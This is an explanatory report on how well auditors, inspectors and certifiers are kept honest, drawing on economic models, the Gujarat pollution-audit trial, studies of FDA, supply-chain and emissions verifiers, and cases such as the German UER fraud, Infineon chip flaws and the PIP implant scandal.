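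Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default, often argue that they depend too much on their reputation for accuracy to risk losing it. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) worked out when this concern is strong enough to keep agencies honest. In their model, an agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good and offers the seller a rating. The seller pays only if it publishes the rating, so an unfavourable one earns the agency nothing. Investors can tell that the agency lied only if the investment defaults.

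Good and bad investments are equally common in the model, and good ones never default. Let *e* be the probability that the agency's signal is right, *p* the probability that a bad investment defaults and *R* the value of the agency's reputation. An agency that sees a bad signal but gives a good rating loses *R* with probability *e* × *p*, so it inflates the rating if its fee exceeds *e* × *p* × *R*. With invented values of 0.9 for *e*, 0.1 for *p* and 10 million for *R*, it would inflate the rating for any fee above 900,000.

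Reputation therefore deters lying only to the extent that later events expose the lie. Bolton and colleagues predict more ratings inflation in boom times, partly because fewer defaults expose bad ratings. Some secret objects may go much longer than a bad loan without visibly failing. A weak random number generator, for instance, can produce keys for years before anyone outside notices that they are easy to guess.

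A second agency can make matters worse because the seller can approach both, publish the better rating and withhold the other, and some investors will take the published rating at face value. Over a wide range of assumptions, the market in the model does better with a single agency, even though two ratings could give investors more information than one.

Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) had taken a more favourable view of competition. In his model, a monopoly certifier reveals only whether a product meets a minimum standard, while competing certifiers may reveal everything. To see why a monopolist would reveal so little, suppose product values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worth nothing. If every seller gets the same certificate, buyers will pay the average value, 50, for a certified product. Even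 the maker of the best product would get nothing without the certificate, so the certifier can charge each seller almost 50 and has no need to offer finer grades.

The two models give different results for competition largely because Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule. The rating agencies in the other model don't, and their clients can suppress a result. Accreditation could therefore make competition between verifiers less harmful by holding them to a published method and requiring them to report every result. Cryptographic laboratories currently report to the government only after a module passes, so if a vendor dropped a strict laboratory halfway through, the government would receive no failing report.

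*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) argues that when a certificate reveals almost nothing, producers have no reason to bribe the certifier, since they cannot buy a better grade. But such a certificate also gives them no reason to spend money on quality. Regimes for checking trade secrets mostly publish a pass or nothing, but they set standards that a producer can fail, so a producer just short of the standard has a strong reason to pressure its verifier.

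Bolton and colleagues examined a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies, under which sellers paid for a rating in advance, regardless of the result. In their model, advance payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the seller can still hide a rating it dislikes, so they add compulsory disclosure of every rating a seller requests. They also warn that agencies paid in advance may put less effort into accuracy, so someone may need to oversee their methods. Even then, a seller could choose an agency known for leniency unless agencies were assigned at random.

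### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested randomly assigning auditors to plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to both the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

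On paper, the system already had many of the safeguards found in carbon markets. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm had to leave a plant after three consecutive years and could lose its certification for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

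The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240, the control group, under the old one. The new system covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
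3. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

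Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
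| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The change was especially clear for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), while back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Under the new system, auditors reported 39% in that range and back-checks found 14%, so some false reporting continued.

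Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system, so the result is not explained by better auditors volunteering for it. The higher fee alone could not have made honesty profitable, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

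Roughly six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

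The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. If the regulator had rarely punished anyone, reports might have become more honest without plants becoming cleaner.

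Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost to plants, auditors and the regulator at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. The benefit depends on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does, and the cost includes the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution but not the expense of running it. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

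*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) uses data from the trial to compare 17 auditors hired by control plants. Fifteen appeared to under-report, though the evidence was statistically clear for only seven, and the worst under-reported by about 1.5 standard deviations. The few accurate auditors seemed to earn more, but with so few auditors this could be chance. Plants with accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. Reputation could keep a few honest auditors in business, but it did not stop dirty plants from hiring the others.

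### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks, so comparing the two groups shows only the combined effect. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, a central fund could pay lenient auditors a higher fee.

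Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling through the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The control group had no such jump. This suggests that auditors became more accurate once they were paid for accuracy. It is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because every auditor under the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, and something else might have changed then too.

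There is less evidence on back-checks. In the final season, auditors who had recently had a back-check at a control plant reported more accurately at other control plants. They had not expected checks there and may have realised that more could follow. Higher pay and monitoring also seem to work best together. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

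The effect of copying the Gujarat trial therefore depends on which parts a government adopts. In 2012 Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. Software now assigns the auditors, so regulators cannot steer a plant towards a favoured auditor. But J-PAL says that industry pays the fixed fee, whereas in the trial the researchers raised the money. A plant that pays a fixed fee still cannot use it to bargain over the result, as long as the plant cannot delay or withhold payment.

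India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) then adopted random assignment in national rules for environmental audits. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, so they did not settle how auditors would be paid. The tasks they list for auditors also include audits assigned by a project's owner, which fits poorly with random assignment.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

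Psychologists have argued that auditors can favour a client without realising it, whereas the basic model treats shading as a calculation. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. They told half that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

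The gap is modest, but the auditors had no real client and stood to gain nothing by approving the accounts. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the ones working for the company again gave more favourable figures, but this difference could have been due to chance.

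A second experiment tested whether people know that they are biased. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, who were not professional auditors, to act out the sale of a company as buyers, sellers and their agents. The agents gave a public valuation, then a private one that only the researchers would see. They could earn an extra $3 if their private valuation was close to that of a panel of experts. The private valuations still favoured the agents' own side, which suggests that the agents believed them. But $3 is a small reward, and volunteers in a brief role-play may try less hard to be impartial than professionals who could lose their licences.

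If the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties may do little good, because people who think they are honest do not expect to be punished. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction" and say that professionals often fail to notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the US financial regulator, adds that publicising a conflict is unlikely to cure it either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* recounts that the accounting profession's American body acknowledged these pressures but held that auditors could still be independent enough for people to rely on their work.

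The Gujarat results fit deliberate falsification better than unconscious bias. An auditor who reports a reading without taking a sample knows what he is doing, and the same firms reported more honestly where their incentives changed. Unconscious bias probably matters more when the verifier has to use judgement, for example in deciding whether an error just under the threshold in a carbon report is still material. Both explanations are reasons to take the choice of verifier away from the client. The main difference between them is whether larger fines would achieve much without that change.

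### Repeating a check on something secret

Pollution readings resemble trade secrets in that the plant controls access, so outsiders cannot easily check what the auditor wrote. But the readings are far easier to recheck than trade secrets. The college staff used the same standard methods as the auditors, needed no access to the plant's commercial secrets, and produced a number that the researchers could compare directly with the auditor's.

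A carbon verifier's work is fairly easy to repeat, because a second verifier can trace the same meter readings and invoices. A second laboratory could also examine exactly the same version of source code, although the vendor would have to trust more people with it. A drug inspection is harder to repeat, since an inspector who arrives ten days later sees different batches and perhaps a cleaner factory. Two honest verifiers may also disagree when the work depends on judgement, so a regulator that paid bonuses for agreement could end up rewarding verifiers for guessing what the back-checker would say.

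Back-checks also work better on verifiers with many clients. In Gujarat an audit team could cover 15 plants a year. If each plant independently had a 20% chance of a back-check, the team would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of facing at least one. At the same rate, a cryptographic laboratory that submitted only the required two reports a year would have a 36% chance.

Random assignment has a drawback when the audited object is secret, because the owner can no longer choose whom to trust with it. If a regulator drew one of 20 firms at random every year, an average of about eight different firms would see the secret over ten years. With five-year assignments, the average would be about two. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for a different reason, which is that some auditors need time to learn a client's business. To limit the risk, the Indian rules bar auditors with a financial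 interest in the project and treat unauthorised disclosure as misconduct that can end an auditor's career.

A regulator can also look for warning signs in the reports, without seeing the secret again. In Gujarat, one sign that auditors were misreporting was that so many of their readings fell just below the limit. Plants might have been aiming for the limit to save money, and the researchers needed back-checks to rule that out. But the pattern could help a regulator decide where to use a small number of back-checks.

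Another option is to plant a known fault and see whether the verifier reports it, an idea that Duflo and colleagues trace to a 2012 theoretical paper by the economist Rahman. Accreditation assessors can already do something similar by giving a cryptographic laboratory a sample module to test. This exposes no client's secret, but a laboratory that recognises the sample may test it more carefully than a paying client's module.

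## Statistical studies of auditors and inspectors at work

Researchers in Gujarat were able to assign auditors by lottery, but regulators rarely allow this. Most evidence on verifiers therefore comes from records of their ordinary work, where a clean report can mean either a clean plant or a lenient verifier. If an inspectorate sends its most experienced inspectors to its worst plants, experience will even seem to cause bad results. Each study below has its own way of separating the verifier's influence from the plant's condition, though none is as convincing as a lottery.

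### When the same inspector comes back

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied what happens after an FDA investigator returns to a medical device plant she has inspected before. They used data from 2000 to 2006. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. In a recall, a manufacturer withdraws or corrects a product already on sale. Recalls are a useful measure because the investigator does not issue them, whereas the number of faults she reports depends on how strict she is as well as on the plant.

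The researchers estimated how a plant's recall rate changed with the number of times the same investigator had visited. They adjusted for the plant's earlier recalls, the number and riskiness of its products, and its owner. In one version they also compared each investigator's visits only with her own other visits, so that a few unusually lenient investigators could not produce the result. Compared with the rate after an investigator's first visit, the recall rate was 21% higher after her second and 57% higher after her third. Inspection results predicted recalls well when the investigator was new to the plant, but became unreliable on her repeat visits.

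The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits, so the 57% is much less certain than the 21%. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also carried out the plant's previous inspection, and the extra recalls followed these back-to-back visits. When a colleague had inspected the plant in between, a returning investigator was associated with fewer recalls, though this finding comes from only 423 visits.

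Siemsen suggested in the press release that familiarity may let a plant relax its standards. The appendix shows no sign that returning investigators recommended official action less often, as would be expected if they had simply gone easy on plants. The plants may have got worse without any change in the investigators' verdicts.

The main weakness is that the FDA did not send investigators back at random. They returned more often to plants making devices that need the strictest form of approval before sale. The researchers adjusted for this but could not adjust for things only FDA managers knew, such as a worrying rumour about a plant one investigator was already familiar with. A recall can also be a sign of good inspection, because an investigator who knows a plant well may be better at getting it to withdraw a faulty device.

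Private auditors show a similar pattern on a different measure. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether factories making clothes, toys, electronics and other goods followed their customers' rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits.

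Short and colleagues compared each factory only with itself at other times, to separate the auditor's effect from the factory's. Auditors reported about 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, and about 1.3 fewer at the third than at the second, presumably because factories fixed what auditors had reported. A returning auditor always comes to a later audit, so she would look lenient even if she were not. The researchers therefore adjusted for whether an audit was the factory's second, third and so on. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit, and the table gives the estimated change in that number when one factor differs.

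| What differs | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent pays, not the customer | −0.6 |
| The best-trained team member has taken one more training course | +0.14 |
| The team is all women, not all men | +0.35 |
| The team is mixed, not all men | nearly +0.5 |
| The audit is unannounced | +0.2 (could be chance) |

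The auditing company told Short and colleagues that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so there is little reason to think it sent lenient auditors to particular factories. A bigger problem is that nobody back-checked the audits. They treat more violations as a sign of a better audit, but an auditor who knows a factory may leave out a trivial fault that a newcomer would write down. They reduced this risk by counting only violations that auditors interpret the same way everywhere.

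The effect of a returning auditor is small, about 4%, and matters mainly because it is in the same direction as the FDA result. FDA investigators do not depend on the plant for their income, so moving inspection from private firms to civil servants would not by itself remove the problem of familiarity.

### Experience of the trade and of the client

Short and colleagues also found that teams reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked for the auditing company, though each extra year added less. Their estimates imply that a team would report about 20% more violations if that member had five years' service rather than one. That increase is several times larger than the drop in reported violations from sending back an auditor who knows the factory.

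The two results conflict less than they seem to. Auditors who visit many factories learn the usual ways to detect problems, such as how to spot child labour when the children have been sent home for the day. Repeat visits to the same factory mostly teach them what they already found there. A rotation rule can limit repeat visits while keeping the benefit of broad experience, if there are enough experienced auditors to rotate. Among FDA investigators, though, experience at other plants had little or no clear relation to later recalls, so the benefit of general experience may depend on the industry or on how researchers measure it.

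Training had a modest effect. Seven extra courses in practical skills, such as spotting falsified payrolls, raised the number of reported violations by about one. A graduate degree made no detectable difference, but an effect would be hard to detect because 87% of teams had no member with such a degree. These results give some support to accreditation bodies that test specific skills, as the American one does with its examination for cryptographic testers, and less to rules that require only a degree.

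The differences between male and female auditors are harder to turn into a rule. The researchers suggest that women may follow rules more strictly, and that female workers, probably the majority in many of these factories, may talk more openly to other women. If the second explanation is right, the result may not apply to verifiers who mainly read source code.

### When clients can choose or pay

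In the supply-chain data, audits found about 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. Customers nearly always decided who would pay, and according to the researchers' interviews, they did not base the decision on a factory's record. This makes it less likely that better-run or worse-run factories chose to pay for their own audits, but who paid was still not assigned at random.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied competition between verifiers using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, but stations can still compete by passing cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and most stations also earn money from repairs and servicing.

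Bennett and colleagues counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each car-testing station and adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, this means each extra rival turned slightly more than 1% of failures into passes. The first rival probably had about three times that effect. The researchers roughly estimated that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had a rival within 0.2 miles.

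Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and cannot lose customers. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby, which suggests that competition, rather than some innocent difference between neighbourhoods, explains the higher pass rates of other stations in busy areas.

The testing rules make one kind of cheating easier on older cars. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can erase the stored fault codes, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which take time on the road to complete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 can take the test with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars can have only one. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones, a difference that is hard to explain without cheating. New stations, which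 had few loyal customers, also responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did.

Bennett and colleagues caution that their result does not definitively prove causation, because stations choose where to open. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to other trades. A single software vendor may be a large part of a laboratory's business, whereas a single driver is a tiny part of a station's. But the vendor has few accredited laboratories to choose from, and the government reviews the laboratories' work.

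Results from China's pilot carbon markets are less discouraging. Researchers compared the emissions that 403 organisations in Beijing reported with the figures that verifiers later settled on. The average gap fell from 17% for 2012 to 4% for 2014 and 2015. In Hubei province, where the researchers had complete data for only 63 firms, the average gap fell from 6% to 5% between 2014 and 2015, which could be chance.

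The Beijing government had assigned and paid the verifiers for three years, then made organisations choose and pay their own for the 2015 reports. Many organisations had changed verifiers, so the researchers could estimate how strict each verifier was by comparing the same organisation's results under different ones. Strictness varied, with one large firm's findings about six percentage points less favourable to its clients than the market leader's. But when organisations could choose, those with unfavourable results were no more likely than others to switch, and those that switched did not move to more lenient firms.

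This seems to contradict the supply-chain result on who pays, but Beijing began checking verifiers' work more closely in the same year that it stopped paying them. Three experts rated every verification report, and a second verifier, paid by the government, visited about a third of the organisations. These back-checks may have kept verifiers honest, as they seem to have done in Gujarat, or one year may have been too short for organisations to learn which firms were lenient. In *Regulating Emissions Data Quality, Cost, and Intergovernmental Relations*, an article on China's later national market, Chen and Li argue that third-party verification tends to be ineffective without enough oversight and support.

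The shrinking gap is also ambiguous, because it could mean that organisations learned to count correctly or that verifiers stopped looking. Across the 1,612 verification reports studied, the average number of reporting errors fell from 3.7 to 1.9 per organisation, with misunderstandings of the rules falling most. That fits with organisations learning, and most of the improvement came before they began paying. But the verifiers wrote those reports too, so the error count is not independent evidence. A separate measurement of the emissions, like the colleges' measurements in Gujarat, would settle the question better.

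### What rotation costs

If familiarity with a plant softens an investigator's findings, rotating investigators could help. INFORMS reports an estimate that the FDA could prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20%, by never sending an investigator to the same plant twice. The extra travel would cost $800,000 a year, or about $8,000 for each recall prevented. The estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls, and travel is the only cost it includes.

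Financial audits give a better idea of the other drawbacks of changing auditors, because the law forces many companies to change on a schedule. Scheduled changes are also easier to study, since companies don't make them in response to a report they disliked. In the United States, the partner in charge of a public company's audit must rotate, although the audit firm can stay. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* reports significantly higher fees and longer waits for the audit report just after a change of partner. Fees and delays don't measure audit quality, though, and a new partner may take longer because she is checking more.

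Dutch law goes further and makes listed companies change the whole audit firm. A study of financial reports for 2012 to 2016 found that errors were more likely in a new audit firm's first year. Audit firms had also offered discounts to win large clients, which may have made the problem worse by leaving less money for the work when the auditors had the most to learn. Even so, a survey found broad support for the rule, including among auditors.

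These findings suggest that changing the individual auditor is cheaper than changing the firm, because the firm keeps its files and some of its knowledge of the client. The EU's carbon rules require a change of individual, while California's require a change of firm. Neither set of financial data measures how much independence each kind of change adds, so the data are not enough to conclude that the European rule is better.

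Ball and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that the FDA avoid sending the same investigator twice in a row. The European carbon rules allow auditors to alternate, and the device data make this look less like a loophole, at least if each auditor starts afresh. Alternation also suits a plant with secrets, because only two people need to learn them. A strict ban on return visits would bring in a new person every time and would be hard to apply in a small office such as the FDA's in China.

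### How often verifiers leak secrets

These studies examined whether verifiers report faults. None measured leaks of trade secrets, and a verifier who reports every fault can still disclose a client's process to a competitor.

Some of the records needed to calculate a leak rate should exist, including defence contractors' reports of lost classified information and cryptographic laboratories' penalty points. But the laboratories' records are confidential, and a loss by a contractor is not the same as a leak by its auditor. A researcher would also need to know how many verifiers had access to secrets and how many leaks went unnoticed.

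A record of no known leaks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a regulator knows of no leak in 300 verifications. If each verification had an independent 1% chance of causing a leak, the regulator would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing none, so it cannot confidently rule out a rate just below 1%. If it traces only one leak in five, the true rate could be nearly 5%. Without better data on leaks, a regulator can estimate how rotation affects inspection quality but can only guess how it affects the risk to the secret.

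## Cases in which verifiers missed the fault or lost the secret

After a scandal, courts, researchers or other auditors often reconstruct what the verifier examined during the check, which statistics about verifiers rarely record. Several such reconstructions cover faults that verifiers missed, and a few cover secrets that regulators lost.

### Oilfield projects in China

Germany makes fuel suppliers cut the greenhouse gas emissions of the fuel they sell. For several years they could meet part of this duty with certificates from upstream emission reduction (UER) projects. These projects reduce emissions at oilfields, typically by capturing gas that the operator would otherwise burn off. The scheme was separate from the EU's carbon market but also relied on private verifiers. The German Environment Agency approved projects on the basis of the verifiers' reports, as the rules provided, according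 to the German government's written answer to parliamentary questions (Bundestag, *Sogenannte Upstream Emission Reduction-Zertifikate*, 2024).

Outsiders had little chance of catching a mistake, because the suspect projects were all in China and the agency's public database gave a project's details only if its sponsor had agreed. The first warning, in August 2023, was an anonymous tip about one project. The agency found from satellite images that work had begun too early for the project to qualify, and deleted the project's certificates. In October, companies in the market began to raise wider doubts. By January 2024 the allegations included false coordinates, dubious permits and projects that might not exist. Critics also asked how verifiers could have visited sites during China's lockdown at the start of the pandemic.

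The German Environment Agency (UBA) has no official powers in China, so it hired the law firm Dentons, whose Chinese partner firm could send people to remote places. Dentons found grounds for suspicion in 45 of 66 Chinese projects, according to a second Bundestag paper. The agency asked 21 projects to allow site visits, and only five agreed without restrictions, according to its September 2024 statement *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*. Seven sponsors withdrew their applications for new certificates after the agency confronted them with inconsistencies and threatened an inspection. The agency's president concluded that satellite images and paper reviews were often not enough to uncover abuse.

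It remains unclear how much the verifiers knew. In 2024 Berlin prosecutors were investigating 17 managers and employees of verification firms on suspicion of deceiving the agency about whether projects existed or qualified. The members of parliament cited a television report of searches at three firms, Verico SCE, Müller-BBM Cert and a company in the TÜV Rheinland group. TÜV Rheinland (2024) said it was investigating internally and cooperating with the authorities. Heinze (2024), a lawyer who gave parliament a written statement, argued that firms had "verified" projects that nobody could really verify. But the verifiers may have been deceived too. *ExxonMobil Hit as Germany Revokes 2.1 Million Carbon Credits From Chinese Projects* cites a German report that names the consultancy Beijing Karbon as the main developer of the suspect projects and alleges that it used deception to make them look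 legitimate.

The agency opened three proceedings that could each lead to an individual auditor's suspension. In a different case, Changemakr reports, the private carbon registry Verra suspended four audit firms, one of them only for its work in China, after they had approved 37 programmes with bogus methane savings from Chinese rice fields.

Germany largely gave up on repairing the UER scheme. It added requirements for verifiers in 2024, but that July it also closed the scheme to new projects, and it stopped counting the certificates towards the fuel quota after 2025. It has since revoked the credits of 30 of the 45 suspect projects, which had claimed 2.1 million tonnes of savings, though only six of those decisions are known to be final. Credits a fuel supplier has already used are harder to cancel, because the authorities must usually prove the supplier knew they were unlawful.

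### Security chips with a flaw in the mathematics

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, login keys and computers. Laboratories evaluated its chips under Common Criteria at levels where evaluators receive design documents and source code. Outsiders without access to either found two serious flaws in the chips' encryption software.

The flaw known as ROCA, which researchers published in October 2017, affected keys for RSA, a common encryption method. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Its public part, *N*, is their product, and the key is safe only as long as nobody can work out the primes from *N*. To find primes quickly, Infineon's software built each one from the formula

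*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of many small primes and the chip picks *k* and *a* at random. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but has only about 99 bits of real randomness. The structure also gives an attacker a head start on finding the primes. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key, a size then in wide use, would take at most about $40,000 of rented computing power.

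Anyone can spot an affected key from its public part. The formula makes *N* leave a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, while an ordinary key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. When divided by 37, *N* leaves one of three remainders, while an ordinary key can leave any of 36. About one ordinary key in 60 would match both patterns by chance, and testing more small primes makes false alarms negligible.

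A team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the pattern while comparing millions of public keys from different chips and programs. It told Infineon in February 2017. Estonia learned from the researchers only at the end of August that about 750,000 of its identity cards were at risk. In November it suspended the cards' digital certificates until their holders could update them. The faulty software had been in use since at least 2012. Infineon responded that BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, had certified the method and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification.

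The evaluators could therefore see the formula, but they evidently did not test whether it left a usable pattern in the keys. The attack was new in 2017, but the mathematical technique behind it dated from 1996. Vendors and governments mostly fixed ROCA product by product, with software updates and replacement keys.

The other flaw, EUCLEAK, became public in 2024. Roche, in *EUCLEAK*, traces it to a single step in making a digital signature. For each signature the chip picks a one-time secret number *k* and computes

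*s* = *k*⁻¹ × (*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *n*,

where *d* is the private key and an attacker can know everything else except *k*. Someone who learns *k* can rearrange the formula to get *d* and then forge signatures. The chip calculated *k*⁻¹ in a series of steps whose timing depended on the number involved, so a probe near the chip could pick up clues to it. Infineon had tried to prevent this by first multiplying *k* by a random 32-bit number. An attacker who recovers the product can simply try all 4.3 billion possible multipliers and compare each resulting key with the public one.

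The attack needs physical access to the chip and specialised equipment, so a stolen login key is at much greater risk than one its owner still has. Roche, who works at the French security laboratory NinjaLab, bought a smart card that has a similar chip and accepts a user's own programs. He used it to learn how the software worked, then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a widely used login key.

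The flaw had survived for 14 years and about 80 evaluations at the highest levels, although specialists had known since the 1990s that timing can reveal secrets. The evaluations were probably far from independent, because laboratories commonly reuse earlier results for unchanged code, and people with the same training tend to look in the same places. Many certificates can therefore rest on very few new examinations of the code. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of catching the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2%. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products with BSI certificates had the flaw and needed recertification with updated software.

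### Breast implants filled with industrial silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women, possibly more, received the implants. European rules at the time required PIP to get a certificate from a private certifier, and it chose TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland approved the design and the factory's quality system but did not have to approve each batch.

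From 1998 to 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP's factory. It never examined the company's business records or ordered a test of the finished implants, although the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices allowed it to arrive without notice and to test products. PIP's founder later admitted that he had told staff to hide the truth from the auditors, and advance notice gave them time to do so before every visit. Invoices would have been harder to disguise, because the company bought far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

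In 2000 an FDA inspector visited PIP's factory and found serious faults in the production of its salt-water implants. The FDA sent the company a public warning letter, but PIP kept its European certificate. After French surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, the French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and discovered the fraud. It found unapproved silicone and took the implants off the market. A court sentenced the founder to four years in prison.

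A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court ruled that the directive did not impose a general duty on certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. A certifier did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. This gave certifiers little incentive to look for faults, since one that found nothing suspicious had no duty to investigate further. The court left liability to national law, and French courts have since held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women.

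The EU changed the rules before the legal battles were over. In 2013 the Commission recommended that certifiers make an unannounced visit at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made these visits mandatory but lengthened the interval to five years. The auditors must also test a sample of devices or check that what the factory makes matches the approved documents. Officials from several countries now jointly assess the certifiers, which makes it harder for one lenient national authority to keep a poor certifier in business.

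### Assessors identified by their email addresses

In the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' computer systems, the mistakes were in how the verifiers were authorised. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations to Perform Cybersecurity* (2025) examined how The Cyber AB, the scheme's accreditation body, had authorised private assessment firms. The Inspector General's staff read the files of 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023 and checked them against 12 requirements.

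Every firm needed a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, who oversees the assessment team. When a firm named one of its employees, The Cyber AB asked for the person's business email address and accepted the person as staff if the address followed the firm's usual format. It did this for seven assessors and ten quality control leads. But a former employee's address can stay active for months, and a valid address doesn't show what the person does at the firm.

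The Cyber AB also authorised four firms without checking that their quality control leads had certificates. Its chief executive said it had not strictly enforced this rule because it did not think the job needed technical skills, and the Pentagon had only stated the rule verbally. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct for two other firms, possibly because the papers went missing when it changed computer systems. Without them it could not have enforced its right to expel a firm for breaking the code, which requires firms to keep clients' information confidential.

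Government assessors, who test the security of the assessment firms themselves, also made mistakes. The Inspector General's staff observed three of these tests and disagreed with one of the assessors' conclusions in two of them. Both disagreements were about the requirement that a firm close accounts nobody has used for a set period. One firm had set no period, and the assessors passed it because it had only two employees. The other had a rule for individual accounts but none for shared ones. The Inspector General thought both firms should have failed. The Pentagon agreed about the two-person firm but argued that the other firm's system did not allow shared accounts.

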